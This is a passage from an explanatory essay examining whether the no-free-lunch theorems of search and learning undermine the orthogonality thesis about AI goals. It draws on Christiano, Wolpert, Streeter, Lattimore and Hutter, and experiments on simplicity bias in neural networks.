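This answer works, because one can describe ways for the claim to fail. It would fail, for example, if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a mental defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they were, and this defect made it worse at planning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested others. According to Arbital, he gives significant probability to the idea that powerful AI systems can keep only certain goals stable as they reflect on themselves, perhaps because retraining can properly supervise only goals about sensory data. In the comments on the entry, he adds that an agent might contain many internal processes that tend to spread for their own sake, and that an agent with some particular goal would have to work to keep them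 in check, while an agent that merely wanted to expand its influence could let them run.

Christiano's exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an editor of the entry, shows how much the claim can vary in strength. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, he thought 99% confidence was far too high, though he would call the thesis "very likely". In his view, the only robust argument for it is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and that argument does not address efficiency.

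He did not think a small gap would matter much. In his toy model, two projects compete to control the future, and the more productive one wins. If productivity typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

None of the failures Christiano describes follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, because they concern how agents work internally and the theorem is about the order in which methods try candidates.

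A different complaint is that the proviso may leave the claim true of very few goals. One commenter on Arbital's entry argued that the thesis is a tautology if the "space of goals" means whatever goals powerful agents can have, and that the interesting question is which goals those are. The reply was that the arguments relying on the thesis don't need every goal. They only need a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser to be possible. Both goals pass the test with the aliens to the extent that people could make progress on them for pay. The proviso excludes a huge number of patternless objectives, but neither of the practical conclusions people draw from the thesis depends on those.

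### Could one planner serve every goal?

The theorem contradicts the one-planner claim only if the claim is strong enough. A planner that accepts any goal and tries plans for ever is easy to build, and the theorem is consistent with it. The theorem does rule out a planner that beats random search on every possible objective within a limited number of tries, because its total over all objectives would be higher than random search's.

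A method can serve all goals equally well without serving them all well. Random search takes the same average number of tries to please each of the 1,000 guests who like only one soup, but it is bad at finding those soups.

Some arguments for the thesis do use a single planner. Armstrong considers an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what its possible actions would lead to, then take the one that served G best. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build Oracles or general-purpose planners.

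The theorem can apply here because the same Oracle works for any G. The Oracle predicts the results of each action, but the human-level AI still has to decide which actions to ask about. If G is patternless and the AI can learn how well an action serves G only by asking about it, the AI might as well ask about actions at random. It would soon find a very good action, but probably not the best one among billions.

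Armstrong's conclusion doesn't require the Oracle to be this versatile. If an Oracle helped with paperclips but was useless for patternless goals, there could still be a superintelligent agent that wanted paperclips. Someone who wanted an agent with a different goal could use a different system. The objection's first premise is that the argument for the thesis needs a planner that works for any final goal. This is true only of arguments that rely on a universal planner, not of the possibility claim, so someone can give up those arguments and keep the thesis.

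People who expect a general-purpose AI usually don't expect a planner that beats chance at everything. *What are the no free lunch theorems* argues that an AI could exceed human abilities across the board without the kind of generality the theorems forbid. Such an AI would only need to handle the goals that people or AI systems are likely to have. Whether the theorem bears on it depends on which objectives one averages over and how one weights them.

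### Do real systems keep goals and competence apart?

The separation claim is that real systems resemble the planner-plus-objective agent, whose goal is "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module", as Armstrong puts it in an earlier draft of his paper. The theorem can't refute this claim because it distinguishes search methods only by the candidates they choose. Two programs that always make the same choices count as the same method, even if one stores its goal separately and the other mixes its goal into everything it does.

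The theorem can bear on the separation claim only where efficiency is concerned. *Orthogonality is expensive* uses it this way, to explain a trade-off between generality and efficiency. On this view, a planner tuned to the goals it usually receives will beat an untuned planner on those goals, so engineers have a reason to let goals shape what a planner is good at.

Such a trade-off would not contradict the possibility claim. An AI whose planning skills were thoroughly mixed up with its desire for paperclips would still be an intelligent agent that wanted paperclips, although its goal would be hard to change. The no-extra-difficulty claim could also hold if each goal had its own efficient design.

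In the comments on Arbital's entry, Christiano raised a possibility that would threaten both the separation claim and the no-extra-difficulty claim. He suggested that an agent may be unable to direct all-purpose behaviour towards an arbitrary goal unless that behaviour already reflects the goal to some degree. If an agent used only a ten-millionth of one per cent of its storage and internal communication for its goal, the goal could guide its large-scale behaviour but not the details. Agents with more complex goals would then have to do at least slightly more work to pursue them. An agent could avoid this by storing a short pointer to its goal, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but Christiano noted that even the pointer might take up more room than the simplest goals.

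## Is it reasonable to treat all objectives as equally likely?

An obvious reply to the objection is that its third premise is true but doesn't apply to any real situation. The theorem weights every objective equally, but the objectives that people and machines face look nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. David Wolpert, who proved the theorem with Macready, agrees on this point. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. He uses that distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. But he also thinks the reply shows much less than it seems to.

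### What the uniform prior commits someone to

Equal weighting is a detailed and confident opinion, although it can seem like the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about the objective. Suppose the cook applies it to the guest's table of marks. Each mark is then like an independent roll of a ten-sided die, so before serving anything, the cook must be about 99.9% sure that the guest's average mark over all 1,000 soups lies between 5.2 and 5.8. The cook must also believe that the chance of the guest giving a one to every soup containing chilli is one in 10 to the power of 900. If the guest then tastes 800 chilli soups and gives them all a one, the cook must still think that the next chilli soup has a one in ten chance of getting a ten.

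Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, proves that all search methods tie if and only if, whatever the searcher has seen so far, all untried candidates have the same chance of having any given value. His example uses genetic algorithms, which encode each candidate as a string of characters. Suppose a searcher samples 1,000 strings from each of two families, where the strings in a family all start with the same characters. The first family has an average value of 0.7 and the second an average of 0.3. Someone then offers a bet on which family's next string will have the higher value. Under the condition for a tie, the searcher can't generalise from the samples, so it has to treat the difference between the families as an extraordinary coincidence and has no reason to back either one.

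The same is true of the non-uniform priors that produce a tie. Under some of them, the cook can learn whether the guest is generally generous or harsh, but never which of the remaining soups is more likely to be good.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss a related theorem about learning from examples. Their example is someone who predicts each morning, from the previous days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average, including the rule of always predicting "tasty". Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse a 1995 criticism by Rao and colleagues that such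 a uniform distribution defines a universe in which learning is impossible. It is then unsurprising, and not very significant, that all learning methods do equally well there.

Wolpert (2021) points out in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that statistical physics starts from a uniform distribution over patterns, such as the arrangements of up and down spins in a model of a magnet, and that thousands of experiments support this. But those experiments concern the microscopic states of matter, so they give no reason to think that a guest's tastes, or the values of different plans, are uniformly distributed.

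### How few objectives have a pattern

The uniform prior gives almost all its weight to patternless objectives. Most tables of values are incompressible, by the same counting argument that applied to strings of coin flips. Fewer than one objective in 2^20, which is slightly over a million, can be compressed by more than 20 binary digits, or bits.

Twenty bits is a tiny saving on one of the cook's tables, which takes about 3,322 bits to write out, so a table that narrowly meets this standard still looks almost completely random. A rule that people would recognise as a taste, such as the earlier one about salt levels, fits easily into a 300-bit program, but fewer than one table in 10^900 has a program that short.

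The theorem's average therefore carries almost no information about how methods perform on patterned objectives. As an extreme case, suppose a method succeeded on every objective that can be compressed by more than 20 bits, while random search failed on all of them. The totals would still balance if the method had about one fewer success per million than random search on the remaining objectives. Such a method may not exist, because patterned objectives can have very different patterns, and no one method may suit them all. But the count shows that a method's losses on patternless objectives can be too small to notice.

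Streeter argues that any objective a computer evaluates in practice must be highly compressible. For an objective that assigns a four-byte value to each 500-byte candidate, a full table of values would take about 2^4005 bits, which no computer could store. The programs people use to evaluate such candidates take up perhaps tens of megabytes, so they are smaller than the table by a factor of more than 10^1000.

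He then proves that limiting program length is enough to break the tie. The proof starts with an objective that has a very short program but many possible shufflings. In the kitchen, this could be a guest who marks each soup by the last digit of its number, with zero counting as ten. Each mark then occurs 100 times, and there are about 2 to the power of 3,281 ways to shuffle the marks among the soups. Suppose that only objectives with programs of at most 3,000 bits can occur. There are fewer than 2 to the power of 3,001 such programs, so most of the shuffled tables have no program short enough. The set of allowed objectives contains the last-digit table but not all its shufflings, so it isn't closed under permutation, and the methods no longer tie.

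The same argument works for any limit that allows the last-digit rule and is no more than 3,280 bits. The upper limit is far higher in larger domains. For 32-byte candidates and one-byte values, Streeter calculates that the tie fails for any limit up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits, and compares this with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The tie also fails for priors that favour objectives with short programs, such as the universal distribution.

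Streeter acknowledges that these proofs show only that some methods do better than others by some measure. They don't show that any method beats random search, or that people would care about the measure.

### When nearby candidates have similar values

To show that a sensible method beats random search, one needs to assume something more specific than that short programs can compute the objectives. The usual assumption, which hill climbing relies on, is that similar candidates tend to have similar values.

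Igel and Toussaint explain why limits on steepness or on the number of peaks break the tie between search methods. If some pairs of candidates are neighbours and others are not, some way of shuffling the candidates will turn a neighbouring pair into a non-neighbouring one, so an assumption about neighbours tends not to hold after shuffling. The assumption can be weak, since it need only concern one component of each candidate, such as the salt. The searcher can also choose what counts as a neighbour, and can base that choice on what the candidates do rather than on how a computer encodes them.

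This again shows only that the methods differ. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* gives a condition on the similarity of neighbours' values under which local search, which moves from candidate to candidate as hill climbing does, beats blind search. Streeter also cites a 2001 result by Christensen and Oppacher, who assumed a form of the principle that nearby candidates tend to have similar values and proved that a simple algorithm called SUBMEDIAN-SEEKER then outperforms random search.

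Auger and Teytaud argued that the tie fails on continuous domains, such as all possible amounts of salt between zero and ten grams. Their argument seemed to provide this similarity without having to assume it, but two later papers dispute what the argument means.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple example of a tie in a continuous domain. Suppose the guest rolls a separate die to set the mark for each possible amount of salt. No mark gives any information about another, so all methods tie. Auger and Teytaud's assumptions exclude this case because they require the objectives to be "measurable", which roughly means regular enough to have an average value over an interval. Alabert and colleagues also found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof, although they think the theorem is correct. Under an additional mild assumption, they show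 that methods can tie on measurable objectives only in the trivial case where the guest gives practically every amount of salt the same mark.

Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, calls the requirement of measurability "artificial". He proves that if a set of measurable functions on an interval is closed under permutation, each function is constant except on a set of points with total length zero. If a function has high values on part of the interval and low values on the rest, some permutations scatter the high points so that they no longer have a well-defined total length, and the resulting function isn't measurable. Restricting the theorem to measurable functions therefore rules out a tie between algorithms in every interesting case. In Vose's view, the no-free-lunch theorem holds for arbitrary domains without this restriction.

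The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether to consider only measurable objectives. The restriction seems fair for objectives that describe physical quantities, and Alabert and colleagues say that a process with independent values at every point can hardly model anything real. But the result doesn't help much against the objection to the orthogonality thesis, because a measurable objective could still swing between one and ten with every extra milligram of salt in a dish, and a cook who adds salt a gram at a time would see no pattern.

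### An orderly universe

In Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, Yudkowsky grants that for every universe in which an action gains five dollars, there is another in which it loses five dollars. But he replies that an agent only has to do well in our universe, which is low-entropy, meaning far more ordered and predictable than a universe whose atoms have random positions.

The entry adds that some impossibility results do apply to our universe. Yudkowsky's example is the second law of thermodynamics, which can also be regarded as a no-free-lunch theorem and prohibits perpetual motion machines under the standard model of physics. One therefore has to check whether the assumptions behind a particular result hold here, and not just say that our universe is special. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that the values of tried candidates give no information about which untried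 ones are good, which is false for a great many ordinary problems.

Razied answered this kind of reply by arguing that no physical law limits the values a goal can assign. He is right that an orderly universe doesn't make goals orderly. But a planner searches among plans, and two plans that lead to the same outcome must have the same value, so the world does limit the values of plans.

Suppose a kitchen robot can carry out a million different sequences of movements. Only 1,000 of these make a soup, each a different one, and all the others leave the same mess on the floor. The guest has one favourite soup, which could be any of them. A robot that tries sequences in random order needs about 500,000 tries on average to make the favourite. A robot with a world model that identifies the sequences that make soup needs about 500. This thousandfold advantage doesn't depend on any pattern in the guest's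 tastes.

The example is consistent with the theorem. No objective here can give one mess a ten and another a two, so the set of possible objectives over movements isn't closed under permutation. But the advantage depends on the goal treating all the messes as one outcome. If the guest gave every splash its own random score, knowing which movements make soup wouldn't help.

### Wolpert's answer

Wolpert's answer begins with a formula. Let s(A, f) be the score of method A on objective f, and P(f) the probability of that objective. The average score of A is then

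Σ_f P(f) × s(A, f)

P(f), the probability of each objective f, contains everything relevant about the world, and s(A, f), the score of method A on f, contains everything relevant about the method. The method does well if it scores highly on the likely objectives, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with P(f). His example is the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on this problem, and he presumes that their work produced methods aligned with the kinds of routes that interest them.

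So a mismatch between a method and P(f) can do as much harm as a match does good. Knowing only that P(f) isn't uniform in the real world gives no reason to choose one method over another, because the non-uniform prior might favour either. Wolpert supports this with another theorem, which shows that all methods perform equally well on average over all possible priors, just as they do over all possible objectives. When all priors have equal weight, every objective is equally likely on average, so the result is the same as under a uniform prior.

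In the earlier salt example, every prior that favours starting with c has a mirror image that favours starting with a, and vice versa. Under the prior on the four salt objectives, starting with c finds a good soup immediately 75% of the time, and starting with a only 25%. The mirror-image prior reverses these figures.

Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods by training each on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and picking the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most errors. The theorems about learning imply that anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation under as many priors as it does worse under. Wolpert doesn't recommend it, and says it is hard to imagine any scientist who would prefer it. He concludes that scientists must share a bias towards some kinds of prior P(f),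 and that this bias is quite difficult to express mathematically, even though nobody disputes it.

A commenter on the blog post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* argues that even if one finds the uniform prior plausible, it should not influence which method one chooses, because every method does equally well under it. Suppose a cook is 99% confident that the eight objectives over a, b and c are equally likely, and gives the other 1% to the prior on the four salt objectives. Starting with c then finds a good soup on the first try 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% for starting with a, and the difference comes entirely from the 1%.

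This argument is sound, but Wolpert's point applies to the remaining 1%. If the cook divided it equally between the salt objectives and their mirror image, a and c would again do equally well on average. The cook needs some reason to think one pattern is more likely than its opposite. Even with such a reason, the argument only supports preferring one method, and a cook who is right to be 99% confident in the uniform prior will gain very little by using that method.

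### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's demand that users justify their choice of prior. Wolpert argued in a 1996 paper that people have no formal justification for using a particular learning algorithm unless they can show that the true prior favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the claim that all algorithms are equivalent also depends on a weighting, which Wolpert has not justified. Averaging over priors doesn't solve this problem, because one can still ask why every prior should count equally.

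They also question whether a probability distribution over all possible learning problems means anything. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, equal weighting needs a defence, and they say that philosophers and statisticians gave up long ago on seeing it as the objectively right response to ignorance. If the probabilities are physical chances, someone needs to explain what process generates learning problems and why it should do so uniformly. Wolpert denies making any such assumption, and in his 2021 paper he calls it a "category error" to read the theorems as resting on assumptions about what we know.

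According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, a weaker statement that doesn't need a prior still holds. No algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone is universal, because each one does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well.

"The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning" (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) argues that the theorems do not threaten many standard learning methods, because these methods take as input both data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. In Bayesian learning, for example, the user supplies a prior over the possible explanations of the data, and without one the algorithm gives no answer. Such a method does not need to work in every possible world. It is justified if it does as well as possible relative to whatever model the user gives it, and guarantees of this kind can be proved. On this basis, the paper concludes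 that cross-validation is more sensible than anti-cross-validation.

This argument depends on the order of quantifiers, as in the difference between every lock having a key and one key opening every lock. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the point from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found that David Hume confused the two in arguing that we cannot justify reasoning from past to future. Each piece of such reasoning may depend on its own assumption, which one can examine separately, rather than all of it depending on the uniformity of nature, as Hume supposed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this doesn't defeat the sceptic, since every local assumption needs its own justification, and so on without end.

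Their paper covers learning and not the theorems about search, but the idea also applies to planners. A planner-plus-objective agent takes a world model as an input, so an engineer can judge the planner by how well it plans given that model. The kitchen robot would do badly in a world with different laws of motion, but the fault would be in its world model. The same planner might work well with a new model.

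### What the thesis needs

Wolpert's theorems rule out a proof, from no assumptions, that one method is better than another, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't need such a proof. The possibility claim is that certain agents could exist, and agents that work in a world like ours would be enough to satisfy it. Even the arguments that use a single planner need only the factual premise that our world has structure the planner can exploit. Nobody can prove this premise without assumptions, but the same is true of the claim that a medicine that worked yesterday will work tomorrow.

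Wolpert is right, however, that the premise has to be specific. Saying only that real goals aren't uniformly distributed doesn't show that any planner does well on them. A defender also has to say what structure those goals have, which is easy for many goals. For example, a plan that makes many paperclips usually still does so after a small change, and if steel wire was useful for making the first thousand paperclips, it will be useful for the next thousand.

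Such regularities come partly from the world and partly from the goal. Regularities in the world, such as which plans lead to the same outcome, help with any goal that values plans with the same outcome equally. Almost all the objectives that the theorem averages over lack regularities of their own. If a planner has to discover a patternless goal by trying outcomes and seeing their values, an orderly world will help it avoid redundant plans but not guess which outcome to try next.

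## Does it help that real objectives are compressible?

A defender of general-purpose planners could reply that nearly all real objectives are compressible, and that a planner can exploit this by preferring simple patterns to complicated ones. The defender would then not have to describe the structure of each goal separately. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make this argument about prediction in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They call the preference universal because it favours structured problems over patternless ones without favouring any one kind of structure. The reply succeeds for prediction but only partly for search, because some very simple objectives are very hard to search.

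### A uniform prior over programs

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every objective the same probability. Everitt and colleagues argue for treating programs alike instead. They assume that some unknown computer program generates the objective, which fits the common view that the universe is computable. To draw an objective from their prior, one would flip a coin for each binary digit of a program, run the program, and use the table of values that it outputs. (They use a code in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the computer knows when to stop reading.)

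Coin flips produce any particular ten-digit program with a probability of one in 2^10, and each extra digit halves the chance. An objective with a short program is therefore far more likely to come up than one that needs a long program. The resulting prior is the universal distribution, which has the formula

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the values of objective f when given the list of candidates, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

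In the kitchen example, this makes a 300-bit rule about salt levels roughly 10^910 times as likely as any particular patternless table, which takes about 3,322 bits to describe.

This prior combines Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. The universal distribution gives the simplest explanation the most weight but still gives the others some. Lattimore and Hutter point out that AIXI, the theoretical agent that Armstrong used in his argument for the orthogonality thesis, has the same bias towards structured problems. This bias allows it to succeed so generally without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems.

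Even if every real objective comes from some program, it doesn't follow that the program's bits were picked as if by coin flips, and people don't choose goals for machines that way. So the universal distribution is still an assumption about which objectives are likely, and Wolpert would ask for a reason to accept it. But it assumes very little. Whatever computable distribution the objectives really follow, the universal distribution gives each one at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, however many candidates there are.

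### Which programming language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A table with no short program in any ordinary language would have a one-character program in a language with a built-in command for printing it. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if one adds a translator, so an object's complexity in the two languages can differ by at most the length of a translator. But each bit of difference can double or halve a probability. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this dependence on language the main limitation of the theory, since one could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity on a finite amount of data.

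Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept the criticism for short sequences of observations. For any continuation of a short sequence, some language makes that continuation the most likely. As the sequence gets longer, the choice of language stops affecting the predictions. They therefore suggest putting earlier knowledge, in the extreme case all scientific knowledge, before the new observations so that the sequence is never short. They admit that it is hard to agree on a formal definition of a "natural" language.

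This answer works better for prediction than for search. A predictor can wait until it has plenty of data. A black-box search starts with no values of the objective and is supposed to finish after seeing only a few, so the choice of language can affect most of the search. An engineer could supply knowledge from earlier searches, but that helps only if the new objective resembles the old ones.

### Predicting with the simplest rule

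Lattimore and Hutter study classification, in which a method sees the correct labels for some cases and guesses the rest. If each case is equally likely to have either of two labels, no method can be right more than half the time on average. If the labellings instead follow the universal distribution, some method does better when there are enough cases.

The proof uses a method that guesses 1 for all the remaining cases if every training label is 1. Otherwise, it guesses all 0s or all 1s, whichever has the better average over the labellings that are still possible. One of these must be right at least half the time on average, because wherever one is wrong the other is right. The gain comes from the all-1s labelling, which is so simple that its probability stays above a fixed level however many cases there are. Describing a labelling that has 1s for all the training cases and a 0 somewhere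 among the rest requires specifying where the 0 is, so its probability falls towards zero as the number of cases grows.

This gain may be minute, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". They get a much stronger one from a method that picks the simplest labelling consistent with the cases it has seen and uses it for the rest. If the correct labelling has complexity K, and the method sees a small, randomly chosen share θ of n cases, its error rate is at most about

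2K / (nθ)

when n is large and the list of cases is itself simple. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule sorts a million cases into two classes, and the method sees a random tenth of them. It then gets at most about 2% of the others wrong. It doesn't need to know in advance what kind of rule is at work.

The proof depends on the training cases being chosen at random. The method's rule agrees with the correct rule on every training case, so any case where the two rules disagree was left out of the training set. If they disagreed often, the two rules could be used to identify many of the cases that were left out. Both rules are short, so they would provide an unusually short description of the selection, which a random selection almost never has.

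The method can fail badly if the training cases aren't selected randomly. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen cases, numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary, in which the correct label is the first digit. If the training data contains only the first eight cases, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is then that all labels are 0, so the method gets the remaining eight cases wrong. With a random selection, it would probably find the right rule. They think that without good training data even the best method is unlikely to do well under the universal distribution.

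No computer can run this method exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating it with ordinary compression software.

### How compressible is real data?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data has the simplicity that these results assume. Using a standard compression program, they reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. If the reviews were a random draw from all possible datasets of their original size, the chance of compressing them this much would be less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

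They then shuffled the data and compressed it again. The reviews now took up 837 megabytes, more than twice as much as before, and a collection of recorded speech grew from 8.36 gigabytes to 9.69. This comparison is more relevant to the no-free-lunch theorem than the sizes themselves, because shuffling changes only the arrangement of the values. Search methods perform equally well on average if and only if all arrangements of the same values are equally likely. In these datasets, the real arrangement is much simpler than a typical shuffled one.

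Goldblum and colleagues also compressed labels with neural networks. A network that predicts labels can compress them, because a label to which it assigns high probability takes few bits to record. For most of the datasets they tried, the network and the compressed labels together took up far less space than a direct list of the labels.

Convolutional networks are designed for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be related. Goldblum and colleagues tested them on unsuitable data by turning tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images. Each column became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no particular connection. The networks still predicted well, and most of their success followed from a mathematical guarantee that depends only on how well a network fits its training data and how much it can be compressed.

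They also combined two image classifiers, a small network that did well on small datasets and a large network that did well on a large dataset, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination scored 93.9% on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, where the large network alone scored 72.0%, and 81.1% on the large ImageNet dataset, where the small network alone scored 69.8%. On CIFAR-100, another small dataset, it scored 72.0%, three points below the small network alone. So a single learner nearly matched the better of the two networks on all three datasets.

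### Do neural networks prefer simple outputs?

A general-purpose learner needs a preference for simplicity to benefit from simple data. Goldblum and colleagues looked for this preference in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the expression behind it got longer, much as it does under the universal distribution. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

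GPT-3 might have learned this preference from the structured text in its training data, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, whose parameters were still random numbers. The models generated sequences of 100 binary digits. The researchers measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest string that produces it when repeated, so 0101... has complexity 2.

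| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, middle size | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest size | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that even untrained language models are biased toward simplicity. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference from coin flips is statistically very clear, but it is only about a third of a digit in 98. Nearly all of the bias on this test comes from training. They found a stronger effect in sequences of ten digits, where untrained models were exponentially more likely to produce the simplest ones. They describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and note that nobody can prove that the pattern holds for all real datasets.

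Later work has tried to explain the preference. During training, engineers often penalise a network's weight norm, which measures how large its parameters are overall. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that this penalty alone is a very strong bias towards simple algorithms. It cites Jacot's 2025 proof of an equivalence between the weight norm and the size of a circuit that does the same job.

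*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is more cautious. It surveys explanations of why networks that fit their training data perfectly still do well on new cases. Their shared idea is that training picks out a simple model from the many that fit. Older learning theory included a proof that simplicity leads to good predictions, but it measured the simplicity of whole classes of models. The newer explanations measure the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. The survey also reports an argument that standard networks are close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tables of data. This is consistent with the convolutional networks' success with airline delays, since a method can do much better than chance on one kind of data and still be a poor choice for it.

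The evidence is good enough to answer the objection for prediction. A planner's world model is a predictor, and neither theory nor practice suggests that engineers need a new kind of learner for each subject. But the planner also has to find good plans, and Lattimore and Hutter remark that the case for optimisation is "more complex", because a search method's choices determine what data it receives.

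### Search under the universal distribution

Everitt and colleagues assumed that objectives follow the universal distribution and asked how many tries a search method needs, on average, to find the best candidate.

They first show that the methods no longer tie. Their proof uses needle objectives, which have the value 1 for a single candidate and 0 for all the others. The needle objective for the first candidate in the list has a short program, such as "1 for the first, 0 for the rest", whose length doesn't depend on the number of candidates N. But there are N needle objectives, and at most N/2 programs have a length of log₂ N − 1 bits or less, so at least one needle objective needs a longer program. When N is large enough, that program must be longer than the one for the first candidate, so the two objectives have different probabilities. Since they also have the same histogram, the condition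 for a tie fails.

Everitt and colleagues prove separately that, on large enough domains, some methods also beat others on the average number of tries needed to find the best candidate, a measure of practical interest. Streeter's earlier proof had left that question open.

The advantage is limited because the average number of tries eventually grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N, for every computable method, as it does for random search.

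Suppose a spiteful guest knows the cook's fixed method for choosing soups. The guest gives a ten to whichever soup the cook would make last and a one to all the others, so the cook has to make all 1,000 soups to find the best one. This objective is about as simple as the cook's method, because a program can compute it by simulating that method. The program wouldn't need to be longer for a billion soups. The universal distribution must therefore give this worst-case objective at least some fixed probability, whatever the number of soups, N. Since the search takes N tries on this objective, the average number of tries under this distribution is at least that fixed probability times N.

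Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating this result, because the fixed probability may be extremely small. If the description of the method is 100 bits long, the probability is about 2^−100, or one in 10^30. With 10^30 candidates, the theorem then guarantees only that the average is at least about one try, which is no restriction. With 300 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10^90 possible plans, and the theorem guarantees an average of at least about 10^60 tries, which is far too many to carry out.

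A typical search could still be much shorter than that average. A method could find the best plan quickly on all but one in 10^30 objectives and still have this average, because the rare failures would take so long. Someone who used the planner a few thousand times would almost certainly never see one. The theorem also doesn't restrict performance measures that stay within a fixed range, such as the best score found so far. It matters most to someone who insists on the single best candidate and cares about the average search time.

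### Simple to describe and hard to find

The spiteful guest's objective is designed to defeat one method, but needle objectives are hard for every method, including ideal ones that no computer could run. Everitt and colleagues consider such methods because no computer could run the best possible method under the universal distribution.

If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, finding it takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average, as usual for a single best candidate. But a program for a needle objective needs only a fixed number of bits to specify that the objective is a needle, plus about log₂ N bits for the needle's position. With a million candidates, the position takes about 20 bits, compared with a million bits for a typical table of 0s and 1s, but the search still takes about half a million tries on average.

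For the same reason, the universal distribution gives needle objectives a share of its weight that stays the same as the domain grows. If the fixed part of the program takes 20 bits, each of the N needle objectives has a probability of roughly 2^−20 divided by N, so together they have about one chance in a million. The average search for a needle gets longer in proportion to N, so the overall average also grows in proportion to N for any method. Everitt and colleagues note that the share may be very small, so some methods could still be much faster than others.

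Needle objectives are easy to predict. A predictor that guesses 0 for every candidate is wrong about only one in a million, which is a nearly perfect score by the usual standard. But a search method has to find that one exception. English's patternless objectives are the reverse, easy to search and hard to predict.

Low complexity helps to some extent, because a simple objective limits which candidates can be best. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) explains that a short program can evaluate every candidate and output the best, so the best candidate's description is only slightly longer than a description of the objective and the set of candidates. The paper argues that this is why highly optimal solutions to many problems in physics should be simple.

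This suggests a general search method that runs all short programs in parallel and tries the candidates they output. If the best candidate has a program of L bits, the method finds it within about 2^L tries. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves a related result for systems that can check whether a proposed solution is correct. Shortening the solution's description by Δ bits speeds up the search by a factor of 2^Δ. If experience with similar problems saves ten bits, the search is about 1,000 times faster.

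These savings run out quickly. Describing the position of a needle among a million candidates usually takes 20 bits, and 2^20 is about a million, so the method saves no tries. It does no better with the 300-bit salt rule, where it only guarantees finding one soup among 1,000 within a limit of more than 10^90 tries. A cook would find that soup in a few tastings, but only because soups with similar amounts of salt get similar marks.

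### Structure that connects candidates

How easy a black-box search is depends mainly on how much one candidate's value reveals about the values of others. Objectives of the same complexity can differ enormously in this respect.

Suppose a plan consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a billion possible plans, and a searcher wants to find one hidden plan among them. One objective counts how many choices a plan has in common with the hidden plan. The searcher can start with any plan and change one choice at a time, keeping each change that raises the value and undoing the others. This finds the hidden plan in at most 31 tries. A second objective, a needle objective, gives 1 to the hidden plan and 0 to every other plan. With this objective, finding the hidden plan takes about 537 million tries on average. The programs for the two objectives are almost the same length, since each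 consists of a short rule and the 30 bits of the hidden plan.

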